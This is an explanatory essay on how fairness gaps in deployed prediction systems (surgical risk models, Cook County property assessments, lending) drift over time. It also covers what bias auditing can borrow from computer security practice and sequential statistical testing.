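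In the table, accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly, and calibration error is the average difference between predicted risks and actual rates.

| Gap | Model | Left alone | Recalibrated for the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients, accuracy | Pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap stayed open |
| Black and white patients, accuracy | Readmission | Stable | Stable |
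| Women and men, accuracy | Readmission | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Women and men, accuracy | Mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy | Pneumonia | Widened | No measurable effect |
| Women and men, calibration error | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Roughly constant, and so larger than if left alone |

Calibration stayed about equally good for Black and white patients in all three models for most of the decade, with or without recalibration, until a gap appeared in the readmission and pneumonia models in 2023. If a hospital had audited calibration by race only once, in 2013, its findings would have held for years. But a single audit of the pneumonia model's accuracy by race that year would have missed a growing problem, because accuracy fell for everyone but fell faster for Black patients.

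The gap between women and men in specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, also widened in all three models. If only the base rates had changed, as in Asiaee and Aryan's example, the gap would have stayed the same. Something about the patients or their records must have changed as well.

The last row of the table shows that a fairness gap can narrow because predictions get worse for one group. The pneumonia model's predicted risks stayed about as good for women but got worse for men. Recalibration then improved the predictions for both groups, but more for men, which kept the gap from closing. It is hard to see this as a harm to women. Anyone monitoring a fairness gap therefore needs to see each group's own figures. The choice of metric also matters, since the same model's accuracy gap between women and men widened over the same years.

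Recalibration for the whole population probably favored men because about ten times as many cases involved men (1,580,989) as women (158,677), so an adjustment that fits the average patient will mostly fit men.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many combinations of model, metric and group without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (p below 0.01). They had too few patients of other races to analyze. They also ran reconstructed models on past records, so no patient's care depended on the models. Judging an update by comparing the updated copy of a model with a frozen one can also mislead. Ceross and Zhu (2026) examined this comparison with simulated audits in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They conclude that anyone who claims an update reduced a disparity needs a statistical method suited to the comparison,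 a stated margin for what counts as a change, and separate figures for each group.

### One valuation system in three housing markets

The surgical records show that gaps moved but not what moved them. Property tax makes the cause easier to see, because sale prices are on record. An assessor assigns each home a value, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to it. If the assessor revalues homes only every few years, the values stand still while the market moves. Here are two homes whose assessments stay fixed for three years:

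| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper home, price | $100,000 | $125,000 | $160,000 |
| Cheaper home, assessed value | $125,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Cheaper home, assessed value ÷ price | 125% | 100% | 78% |
| Dearer home, price | $400,000 | $420,000 | $440,000 |
| Dearer home, assessed value | $420,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Dearer home, assessed value ÷ price | 105% | 100% | 95% |

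In the first year, the owner of the cheaper home pays 19% more tax per dollar of value than the owner of the more expensive home. In the second year they pay the same rate, and in the third the owner of the more expensive home pays 22% more. An auditor could reach a different verdict each year without the assessor changing any assessed value.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied a real case in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county used to value homes with a simple statistical model for each township plus undocumented staff adjustments, and it over-assessed cheaper homes. A new assessor replaced this with a machine-learning system that uses much richer data on buildings and locations. Because the county reassesses a third of its territory each year, the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

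Liu measures unfairness by the price slope, which is how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as the price rises, with the ratio and the price both on logarithmic scales. The slope serves as a fairness gap when people fall along a scale instead of into two groups. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio. At −0.46, a home is assessed about 38% higher per dollar of value than a home worth twice as much.

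| Area and year | Price slope before | Effect of the new system | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.216 | 40.0%, 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | −0.22 | +0.03 to +0.05, not distinguishable from zero | 17.1%, 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.39 | +0.007, not distinguishable from zero | 26.7%, 26.7% |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes. Liu calculates that the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. The cheaper home's owner would save about $660 a year if the whole adjustment came from lowering that home's assessment.

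The statistical strength of the Chicago result depends on the method used to measure it. The sample contains 176,567 sales in 38 townships, but the county introduced the system one region at a time, across only three regions. If each township counts as separate evidence, the p-value, which is the chance of an effect at least this large if the reform had done nothing, is below 0.01. Liu's preferred method, which works at the level of regions, gives 0.03 when the analysis accounts for neighborhoods' racial makeup and 0.08 when it doesn't. A third method treats the reformed region as if the county had picked it at random. Chicago had the largest effect of the three, so the p-value is one in three, the lowest possible with three regions.

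The timing is more convincing than any of these numbers. The slope changed in the quarter the new values took effect and stayed changed for the two years Liu tracked it. Two reassessments by the same office before it had the new system moved the slope by at most 0.05.

In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate, so there was little to fix. In the south, homes were as unfairly assessed in 2017 as Chicago's. Between 2017 and 2022, prices there nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This reduced the over-assessment of cheaper homes, as in the first two years of the example above. The slope had already shrunk from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county replaced its 2017 values, so a home's extra burden compared with one worth twice as much fell from about 38% to 30%.

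Price growth in the same cheap neighborhoods then slowed to 4% in 2023, from 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022. Because the new system had learned from the boom years, its values were too high in the neighborhoods that had been rising fastest. In Chicago, such neighborhoods kept rising after the reassessment, so the same kind of system set their values too low, which happened to favor owners of cheaper homes. Anyone who studied only Chicago would have credited the software with all of the improvement, though it might have looked like a failure to someone who studied only the southern suburbs.

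The evidence comes from one county, and Liu can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the richer data and new procedures that came with it. In 2021 the office also applied a correction that directly flattened the slope. It dropped the correction for Chicago's 2024 reassessment, which still achieved about seven-tenths of the flattening. Part of any measured slope also comes from chance variation in sale prices. A home that happens to sell for an unusually high price will look under-assessed even if the assessor valued it correctly, so a fair system would still show a slope somewhat below zero.

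### When decisions change the people

House prices moved for reasons that had little to do with the assessor, but in other settings the system itself causes the change. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, predictive policing. When software sends more officers to an area, they record more incidents there, and those records lead the software to send more officers. An auditor who compares the predictions with recorded crime will find them accurate, because the system helped produce the records.

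A useful system can also distort its own records. Davis and colleagues warned in 2022 that an effective medical tool will lead doctors to prevent some of the outcomes it predicts. The warnings for those patients then look like false alarms, and a model retrained on their records may stop flagging similar patients who are at risk. If doctors acted on the warnings more often for men than for women, the false discovery rate would rise faster for men, and a monitor would report bias against men, the group the tool had helped most.

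Lending is the case that researchers have worked out most fully. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled how a bank's decisions change its customers' credit scores. (This is Lydia Liu of Berkeley; the author of the Cook County study is Meng Liu.) A loan helps a borrower who repays it and hurts one who defaults. Suppose repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability r, the expected change is

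75 × r − 150 × (1 − r)

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if r, the chance of repayment, is above 67%. If the bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $5 on a default, it breaks even only when r is 83%. A bank free to maximize profit will therefore turn away everyone whose r is between 67% and 83%, although a loan would on average improve their scores.

Suppose a regulator requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in both groups, and one group has lower scores. The bank has to go further down the list in that group. The new borrowers gain on average if it stops above 67%, but if it goes well below, defaults lower the group's average score and a rule meant to protect the group harms it. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because a profit-seeking bank would rather make some bad loans to a few people than refuse good customers in the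 larger group.

Another standard requires equal true positive rates, which means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. This avoids the harm in some of these cases, but it can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Liu and colleagues proved that either standard can raise the group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on the numbers. A fairness standard is more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

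*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), a successor paper, examines the opposite possibility, that ignoring fairness also harms the lender. It simulates 500,000 applicants using American credit score data. The lender has a fairness weight between 0 and 1, and a higher weight means more effort to reduce rejections in the group that suffers most of them. Before the lender assesses applicants again, their scores change. Default lowers a score by 150 points and rejection lowers it by 50. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, any weight below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that helped the lender or the worse-off group and harmed neither. When repayment raised it by 150, that threshold rose to 0.27. This happens because some applicants just below the break-even point repay their first loan and come back as better customers.

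This favorable result depends on the definition of fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues had the lender equalize the two groups' rejection rates, it did so partly by rejecting more white applicants. The lender's losses were lowest when it ignored fairness altogether.

They also found that monitoring accuracy can be misleading, because a lender's accuracy can improve when its customers become worse off. In one simulation, repaying a loan earned no points and defaulting still cost 150, so scores could only fall. As the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, their scores dropped. Rejecting them the next time then counted as a correct decision, which raised the lender's accuracy.

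Both lending papers model the effects of only one round of lending decisions. They use real credit scores but rely on assumptions about how loans change those scores, and the 2018 model also assumes that a rejection does no harm on average. They show possible effects of feedback, whereas the surgical and property studies measured drift in actual records.

### By the calendar or by a trigger?

Many rules require audits on a fixed schedule. New York City, for example, requires yearly audits of hiring software. A fixed date is easy to enforce and doesn't rely on anybody noticing that something has changed. But a gap can open between audits. In the southern suburbs of Cook County, the price slope moved by nearly a fifth within a single three-year cycle. Liu suggests auditing in response to market changes instead. The county could compare assessed values with sale prices in cheap and expensive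 areas at any time, and order a full audit when the results for the two diverge. Liu has not tested whether this would work better than a fixed schedule.

In the VA study, the drift detector prompted up to six recalibrations of a model, but it measured calibration for all patients together, so it could not detect that the pneumonia model's accuracy was falling faster for Black patients. A trigger meant to protect fairness has to track the metric in the fairness standard separately for each group.

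That takes a lot of data. The VA operated on about 3,700 women per quarter. Only about 1% of all its surgical patients died within 30 days, so there were fewer than 40 deaths a quarter for checking the mortality model for women. A single hospital would have a handful. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a small change in such numbers will often go off by chance, and adjusting a drift detector to give fewer false alarms makes it slower to detect real changes. Cook County's task is easier because it has thousands of sales a year.

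An operator can recognize some audit triggers without statistics. Vanderbilt knew that it was about to run its suicide model on new kinds of patients, and an operator in that position can schedule an audit for the same month. Sudden outside events can also trigger an audit. Davis and colleagues recount that early in the coronavirus pandemic, alerts from a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose by 43%, which led to the model's temporary shutdown. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gaps between racial groups changed most in the test years 2020 and 2021, under simulated recession conditions. A lender could reasonably treat a jump in unemployment as a reason to audit early.

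An operator that chooses its own trigger can also set it so high that it never prompts an audit, so it makes sense to keep a yearly audit as the minimum and use triggers only to add more. The right interval depends on the fairness standard. An operator held to equal selection rates has to audit again whenever the groups' base rates move apart, while one held to equal error rates may not need to.

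Feedback is hard to detect with either approach. Loans change borrowers gradually, no outside event marks the change, and the lender's accuracy may be rising in the meantime. To detect feedback, auditors would have to find out how people the lender assessed a year or more earlier have fared, including those it turned down.

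## What can bias work borrow from computer security?

No test before release could have found the gaps that opened in the surgical models, because the patients and records that caused them did not exist yet. Computer security engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They expect to release flawed software, and they have routines for finding and repairing the flaws while people use it. Galinkin, a researcher at the security company Rapid7, proposed that AI developers use the same routines against bias and other harms. Some of the routines transfer easily, but others depend on features of security that bias lacks.

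### Why security work never ends

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will do what its specification requires on every possible input, which is called formal verification. No method can do this for all programs, because it could then also decide whether any given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Engineers instead prove narrower things about particular programs. Even then, Galinkin notes, the proof often takes more engineering than the software itself, so most software goes without one. Proofs that took less work would help, but a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and whoever wrote the specification may have left something out.

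Most developers therefore rely on testing, which covers only the cases that testers try. Testers do find some security flaws, so the security expert Schneier (2000) went too far when he claimed in *The Process of Security* that no amount of testing by early users will uncover them. But he had good evidence that flaws survive. Programmers had known since the 1960s about the buffer overflow, a common mistake in how programs handle memory, yet it still accounted for over two-thirds of the warnings issued in 1998 by CERT, an American center for security alerts.

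Conditions also change after release. ACM Queue points out that people use most software for many years while its surroundings keep changing, which can create weaknesses its makers never foresaw. Attackers improve as well. Microsoft's *security development lifecycle (sdl)* page, summarizing the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, describes how AI has cut the time, expertise and money needed to find and exploit a weakness.

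Schneier's conclusion that "security is a process, not a product" became a motto of the field. A company that buys a protective program still has to limit what each user can do, watch for signs of intrusion, and close the hole and repair the damage after an attack. The aim is to keep risk manageable. Schneier observed that credit card fraud cost $10 billion a year in the United States, but Visa and MasterCard showed no sign of going out of business.

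### From motto to routine

Microsoft built a process of this kind into its engineering with the Security Development Lifecycle, which Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Secure Software Development* (2024) dates to 2004. All development teams at Microsoft must follow its five phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Each phase has mandatory checks and approvals. Training comes before these phases, and incident response follows them. The company credits the lifecycle with reducing the number and severity of flaws and the cost of development.

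After twenty years, Microsoft (2024) announced a "continuous" version of the lifecycle, and Microsoft (2026) has since extended it to AI. One reason for the extension is that developers now update models faster than traditional reviews can follow, which leaves less time to observe long-term effects. This reason applies equally to bias. Microsoft treats its AI policies as "living documents" and revises them in light of research and real incidents, but these policies mainly concern attacks and data leaks rather than unfair decisions.

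American government agencies have a routine for systems that are already running. An official must authorize each system before an agency uses it. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, observe that this decision rests on evidence from one point in time, while systems and their surroundings change. A one-off bias audit has the same weakness. Their guidance, which NIST published as SP 800-137, sets out six steps:

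1. Define a strategy, based on how much risk the organization will tolerate.
2. Establish a program, with metrics and a frequency for each check.
3. Implement it and collect the data.
4. Analyze the data and report the findings.
5. Respond, by reducing the risk, accepting it, avoiding it or passing it to someone else.
6. Review and update the program itself.

The last step matters most when standards change. Dempsey and colleagues want officials to review new laws and policies for changed requirements, and Radack (2011), in *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security*, adds that they should check whether their metrics are still relevant. Without this step, a fairness monitor could keep measuring selection rates for years after a regulator had switched to error rates.

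"Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk, and the right interval differs from one part of a system to another. Dempsey and colleagues recommend more frequent checks on parts that change often, have known weaknesses or would do serious damage if they failed. An employer could likewise check its applicant-screening program's settings every week and its written job requirements once a year. Federal law already required agencies to assess their security controls at least annually, so the guidance combines a fixed minimum with extra checks where the risk is higher. The surgical and property records suggest a similar approach for bias.

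Automation makes frequent checks practical. O'Reilly's *Machine learning tools for fairness, at scale*, an early argument for borrowing from IT operations, called for "fairness dashboards" because no team could retest thousands of models by hand. But Dempsey and colleagues warn that a dashboard can give a false sense of security unless somebody keeps checking that its metrics still matter. They compare metrics from unchecked controls to readings from an uncalibrated scale.

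### A hiring tool goes through the cycle

Galinkin adapts this tradition into a cycle of five steps: planning and review, design review, harm modeling, penetration testing and incident response. After an incident, the team returns to planning. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a chain of warehouses wants a tool to screen applications for supervisor jobs. A parser turns each résumé into a list of jobs, dates and certificates. A model scores the list, and everyone above a cut-off gets an interview.

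During planning, before anyone writes code, the team reviews problems in earlier systems and decides what it will do if it has to switch off the new one. The warehouse company writes down and dates a fairness standard that requires women's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of men's, and vice versa. It arranges for recruiters to read applications by hand if the tool fails, and lets the head of recruitment order this without further approval. It also considers whether it needs the tool at all. Galinkin wants every team to keep comparing its system with using no AI.

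In a design review, the team follows the data through the whole system. Galinkin's questions include how the team will detect drift, whether the logs would let it trace a complaint, which inputs could cause trouble, and what happens automatically after a prediction. The company discovers that the tool deducts points for gaps between jobs, and has that input removed because it would count against people who had stopped work to raise children. The company also learns that the supplier planned to store only final scores, so it asks the supplier to keep the résumé, the parser's output, the score and the software version for every applicant. Applicants give their sex on a separate form that is not given to the model.

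The next step adapts threat modeling, in which security engineers imagine how an intruder might get in. Some do this before the design review, but Galinkin puts it afterwards because an undesigned system has too many possible threats for them to be useful. He also asks how the system itself could hurt people. His example is a dataset for training malware detectors that records the language of the computer on which each program was written. A developer might conclude that Chinese is a warning sign and block Chinese websites, which would cut Chinese speakers off from legitimate sites. A team might accept such a risk, but it should record the decision so that it can revisit it.

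The warehouse company asks its recruiters and current supervisors who might lose out unfairly. They mention people with foreign certificates and people who have worked part-time, since résumés describe part-time jobs in many ways. The company adds a list of equivalent foreign certificates. It has no ready solution for part-time work, so it records the problem.

In a penetration test, a trusted team attacks a system as a hostile outsider would. Galinkin widens the term to include searching for harms the system causes without any attacker. He insists on testing the whole system as people will use it, because a later stage can correct a model's bias or amplify it. The test should include the people who act on the results. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, cite an experiment in which participants saw an algorithm's risk estimates for defendants before giving their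 own. On average, they raised the estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

The company's testers submit pairs of résumés that differ in a single detail. Changing a man's name to a woman's does not change the score, but when they change one job from full-time to part-time, the parser sometimes leaves that job off its list. The supplier corrects the fault, and the company starts using the tool. Few organizations did even this much testing when Galinkin wrote. He cites a survey in which only three of 28 had tested the security of their machine-learning systems.

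### The tool fails in the summer

Through the spring, 30% of men and 28% of women pass the screening. In June the supplier ships an update. Over the summer 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 280 of the men and 200 of the women pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's has fallen from 0.93 to 0.71, which is below four-fifths.

Many organizations would have no plan for what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said the next step was often unclear. Security teams follow a routine called incident response, in which they contain a failure, find its cause, repair it and record what they learned. Galinkin's version begins by establishing what the harm is, and then has three parts.

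The first is continuity, which means keeping the work going while the team investigates. How much the team should change in the meantime depends on the harm. Galinkin suggests that courts could suspend a discriminatory sentencing tool and let judges decide as they did before, while Twitter could leave its biased image-cropping program running during repairs. The warehouse company switches to reading applications by hand. Recruiters can be biased too, so the company keeps calculating the same selection rates for their decisions.

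Root-cause analysis starts with what has changed since the system last worked acceptably. The company still has the old software, so it runs the summer's applications through both versions. It then swaps the components one at a time, which engineers call an ablation study.

| Parser | Scoring model | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 300 | 280 | 0.93 |
| Old | New | 300 | 280 | 0.93 |
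| New | Old | 280 | 200 | 0.71 |
| New | New | 280 | 200 | 0.71 |

The first row rules out a change in the applicants, because the old software would have treated them much as it treated the spring applicants. The other rows show that the new parser is the cause. The update brought back the fault with part-time jobs that the testers had found before release.

Finally, the company has to remedy both the cause and the harm. It fixes the cause by restoring the old parser. By comparing the two sets of results, it also identifies 100 people whom the faulty parser rejected, 80 women and 20 men. The monitor raised the alarm because of the women, but the fault harmed anyone whose part-time work the parser dropped. The company offers all 100 an interview, though some of the summer's jobs have gone to other people. Galinkin regards repairing harm as much harder than repairing software, and leaves open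 who should pay for it.

The team then returns to planning and decides to rerun the paired résumés after every update and to report results for part-time workers separately. Galinkin expects each cycle to be quicker than the last. A team can also end a cycle by deciding to stop using the system.

### What Galinkin takes for granted

The warehouse company was well placed to find the problem because it knew its applicants' sex, had kept the old software and wanted to find it. Galinkin admits that his framework depends on strong assumptions of this kind. He assumes that an organization can identify a harm, can resolve it with enough care, and wants to do so and will spend money on it. He also assumes that it has people with the right skills, though he says that most organizations don't. He reports no trial of the framework, so the case for it rests on the analogy with security.

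The assumption that organizations can identify harms is doubtful because teams mostly look for the biases they expect. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker on how other biases come to light: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". The warehouse company's monitor compared men with women. If part-time work had been equally common among both, the same fault could have rejected just as many people without creating a gap for the monitor to detect.

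There is even less reason to assume that organizations want to look for bias. Schneier complained in 2000 that software makers had little reason to make secure products, because buyers couldn't sue over flaws or tell good security from bad. Job applicants rejected by a screening tool know even less than those buyers did, because they don't see how it scored anyone else. A company that suffers a break-in often loses its own money or secrets, whereas a biased screening tool mainly harms people the company never hires. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also described competitive pressure as an obstacle to monitoring. Galinkin's cycle gives organizations a method to follow if they want to look, but it doesn't give them a reason to adopt it.

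### Bias usually has no attacker

Security engineers prepare for an opponent who studies the system, looks for its weakest point and tries a new attack when they fix it. Usually, nobody is trying to make a hiring tool unfair, so critics could reasonably say that methods designed to stop an opponent don't suit work on bias.

The difference changes how one should measure a flaw. A security flaw that affects one input in a million can still be serious, because an attacker who knows about it will use that input. Applicants don't choose their résumés to trigger a bias, so the harm depends on how many of them it affects. The parser's fault made 100 of 2,000 applicants miss an interview. At a firm where hardly anyone had worked part-time, it might have affected two or three. A successful penetration test therefore shows that a bias exists but gives little information about its size, so someone also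 has to count the people affected. Bias is the easier problem in this respect, because a random sample of hiring decisions gives a fair estimate of the gap, while a random sample of network traffic may miss the only intruder.

Detection is harder, though. Schneier advised companies to watch their logs because successful attacks leave traces there. A single biased rejection looks the same as one made for a good reason. The evidence appears only when someone compares the results of many people, so an alarm that reacts to one suspicious event will not work.

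But much of security applies even when there is no attacker. Companies use their continuity plans after floods and fires as well as break-ins. Dempsey and colleagues' monitoring program tracks changes in equipment, settings and legal requirements, which can happen without malice. Changing conditions can also break an AI system, and the same records and plans help then. Some of the harms Galinkin describes do involve an opponent, such as a user who corrupts a system's training data in a way that harms other users.

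The operator is a more awkward opponent. In security, the organization that owns the system is normally the defender, but an organization accused of bias may want to appear fair at the lowest cost. Buyl and De Bie describe "ethics-shopping", in which companies promote whichever interpretation of fairness suits their existing goals. NIST's guidance allows assessors from inside the organization if they are independent of the system's operation. That arrangement is weaker for bias, because the whole organization may benefit from a favorable result.

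### Who writes the policy?

A security team can usually say what counts as a breach. If the policy allows only payroll staff to read salary records and a warehouse clerk reads them, that is a breach. With bias, people may agree on every number and still disagree about whether anything is wrong, as they did over COMPAS. Buyl and De Bie cite a survey that listed 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no decisions alone, and studies in which ordinary people did not agree on one.

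Security differs less from bias work than this contrast suggests, because its policies are also choices. NIST's first step depends on how much risk senior officials decide to tolerate, and sensible organizations can decide differently. Security goals also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords keeps strangers out but also locks out forgetful employees. Security teams settle such questions in advance and write down the answers, and operators can do the same with a fairness standard. The warehouse company knew in August that it had an incident because it had chosen a metric and a tolerance in January.

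Bias work can borrow the written policy from computer security, but writing a standard down doesn't make it legitimate, and the operator shouldn't be its only author. A company that sets its tolerance for lost data is partly deciding about its own losses, whereas Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, in designing the tests for its fraud model, was deciding how much unequal treatment other people should put up with. Legislators can set part of the policy, and operators can consult the people their systems assess.

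A disputed standard also complicates root-cause analysis. Galinkin tells investigators to look first at what has changed in the system. If the warehouse company's tool had failed because a new law required employers to compare age groups as well, investigators would not find the cause in the software's history. They therefore also have to check whether the standard or the applicants have changed before blaming an update.

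### A repair can cost someone else

When a software company closes a security hole, all its honest customers are usually better off, but bias repairs often involve something scarce, so some people can lose out. Suppose the warehouse company can hold only 480 interviews for its summer applicants, the number who passed with the faulty parser. To save time, a manager leaves the parser unfixed and sets separate cut-offs for men and women so that 240 of each pass. The selection rates are now equal, so the monitor shows no gap, but 40 men have lost their interviews. The 40 additional women are those with the next-highest scores, so most of the applicants whose part-time work the parser dropped still don't get interviews. In the United States, separate cut-offs would probably also violate the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

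This repair satisfied the fairness standard but left the original fault in place. This can happen because, as Buyl and De Bie explain, a group's average can look fair if gains for some members offset losses for others. Galinkin also cites work showing that a supposedly fair method can leave every group worse off.

Even the right repair leaves some people worse off. With the old parser back, 580 people score above the original cut-off. The company must raise the cut-off to get down to 480, so some people who would have been interviewed under the faulty parser no longer are. Their complaint is weaker than that of the 40 men, because they would have got their interviews through a mistake about someone else. The loss is still real for them, as it was for transplant candidates when others regained their waiting time.

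Security patches can do harm too. SecurityWeek describes one that introduced a new flaw, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and left systems less secure than before. Engineers protect themselves by testing a patch, releasing it to a few users first and keeping the old version in case they need it, and these precautions would also help with bias. But more careful programming could have prevented the harm from that patch, and it cannot give 580 people interviews when there are only 480 places. Anyone repairing a biased system has to decide who should be made worse off, and can only do that openly by comparing every group's results before and after the repair.

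### Does repair excuse bad design?

Security engineers have long argued about "penetrate and patch", the habit of releasing software, waiting for someone to break into it and then repairing the hole. Marcus Ranum, writing for USENIX, described it as an endless cycle of finding and fixing bugs. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) argued that engineers should abandon it and analyze code while they are still writing it. McGraw added in a 2005 column that late testing finds problems when little time or money is left to fix them, and that fixing one or two holes makes everyone feel good but may leave the system no more secure. In *Application Security Testing Tools*, McGraw also wrote that no one can "test quality in" once the code is finished.

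The criticism applies at least as strongly to bias. Suppose the hiring tool had learned from records of which past employees managers promoted, and the managers had favored men. The ground truth would be wrong. A monitor that used the same promotion records would report accurate predictions, and adjusting the cut-off would not fix the predictions. Before training, the company could easily have chosen a different outcome to predict. After two years of use, it would need new records and a new model, and would owe something to many rejected applicants.

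Penetrate and patch also has defenders. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) argued, in reply to Ranum, that the practice was essential. McGraw himself accepted that penetration tests have one real advantage, because they examine a system in its actual surroundings. Even a well-designed system needs repair when its surroundings change.

Galinkin's framework avoids the worst of the problem because planning, design review and harm modeling all come before release. But an operator could easily adopt only the last step, promise to deal with complaints, and call the result responsible. Root-cause analysis offers some protection if it includes finding out why the earlier steps missed the fault. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) suggests treating each bias as evidence of a weakness in the data, the assumptions or the design. On that approach,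 a third incident with the same cause is a reason to rebuild the system, even if the operator dealt with the first two quickly.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake of following every step without achieving anything. Errata Security's *Cybersec-cliché* (2013) complained that unskilled staff hide behind process, which then uses up resources to sustain itself. Shostack + Friends' *Security is about outcomes, not about process* (2009) asked whether a manager would rather report a year without incidents that nobody could explain or nine thefts of the customer database despite a highly rated security program. For bias, an unexplained year without complaints is less reassuring, because rejected applicants may simply not know how others did. Operators should therefore publish the fairness gap along with their account of the process.

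### What to keep and what to leave

| | Security practice | Use against bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries over unchanged** | Log inputs, decisions and software versions | The same |
| | Plan in advance for switching the system off | The same |
| | Rerun old tests after every update | The same |
| **Needs alteration** | Write a policy that defines a breach | Date it, and give people outside the organization a say |
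| | Imagine how an intruder could get in | Ask who could lose out, including the people the system assesses |
| | Treat one successful attack as proof of a serious flaw | Count how many people the flaw affects |
| | Look for what changed in the system | Also check the caseload and the standard |
| | Confirm that a patch closed the hole | Compare every group's results before and after |
| **Fails** | Raise an alarm over one suspicious event | One decision rarely reveals bias |
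| | Install every update immediately | An update can create or move a bias |
| | Give every customer the same repair | The effect depends on local applicants |

Schneier's advice to install all patches and upgrades immediately makes sense when attackers are already exploiting the flaws being fixed. The warehouse company installed its June update without testing it for bias and rejected 100 people as a result. Waiting a week to rerun the paired résumés would have done the company very little harm. Prompt patching and bias testing can conflict if a supplier puts a security fix and a new parser in the same update. The company would then do best to install the update immediately, have recruiters read the applications themselves, and return to automatic screening when the bias tests are complete.

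Sharing repairs works in security because a flaw in a program is usually present in every copy. Buyl and De Bie argue that fairness solutions don't transfer well between settings because they depend on local circumstances and on compromises between the people involved. The restored parser would help part-time workers anywhere. But a cut-off that keeps men's and women's selection rates close at a chain of warehouses might open a gap at a hospital whose applicants have different work histories, so the hospital would have to measure its own selection rates.

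## How does a monitor tell a real gap from chance?

A system that treats two groups exactly alike will still show a gap between them in almost any sample. Suppose a lender's software approves half of all applicants whatever their group, and an auditor examines 100 decisions from each of two groups. The approval rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points in nearly one audit out of five. An operator who investigated every gap of that size would waste a lot of effort, but ignoring them all would mean missing real ones.

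The usual method is a significance test. The auditor calls a gap significant if its p-value, the chance that a fair system would show a gap at least as large, is below 5%. This works for a one-off audit but not for repeated tests of a running system, because each new test is another chance of a false alarm.

### Looking too often

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors wanted to check results while patients were still enrolling. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that a comparison of two equally good treatments will produce at least one significant difference if someone keeps testing the accumulating data at the 5% level:

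| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

False alarms build up even faster if an operator tests each week's decisions separately. Each week's test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, so a perfectly fair system has a 93% chance of failing at least one test in a year. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried uncorrected repeated tests on models built from credit, census and health insurance data. In some settings, the false-alarm rate was around 50% or higher.

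A stricter threshold solves the problem if the auditor knows how many tests there will be. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at a threshold of 1.07% carry the same overall risk of a false alarm as one test at 5%. But tests of a live system continue for as long as it runs, so their number isn't known in advance. Chugg and colleagues also tried a correction that halves the threshold for each new batch of data, so that the risks never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth batch the p-value has to be below 0.005%, which makes a gap that opens late very hard to detect.

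### A bet that the system is unfair

Chugg and colleagues replace the p-value with a bet. An auditor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets that the system favors group A over group B. The auditor takes one decision from each group and writes a = 1 if the system approved the person from group A and a = 0 if it refused, and likewise b for group B. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the stake by

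1 + k(a − b)

Here k is the share of the stake at risk, and the auditor must choose k before seeing the pair. With k = 0.2, the stake grows by 20% if the system approved only the person from group A, shrinks by 20% if it approved only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

If the groups have equal approval rates, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected multiplier is 1, so the average stake stays at $1 however long the auditor plays. Suppose the auditor stops on reaching $20, and the chance of ever getting there is q. The average final stake is then at least 20 × q, since the stake can never fall below zero. But the average can't exceed $1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every pair, for as long as the system runs, and the chance of ever raising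 a false alarm is still at most 5%.

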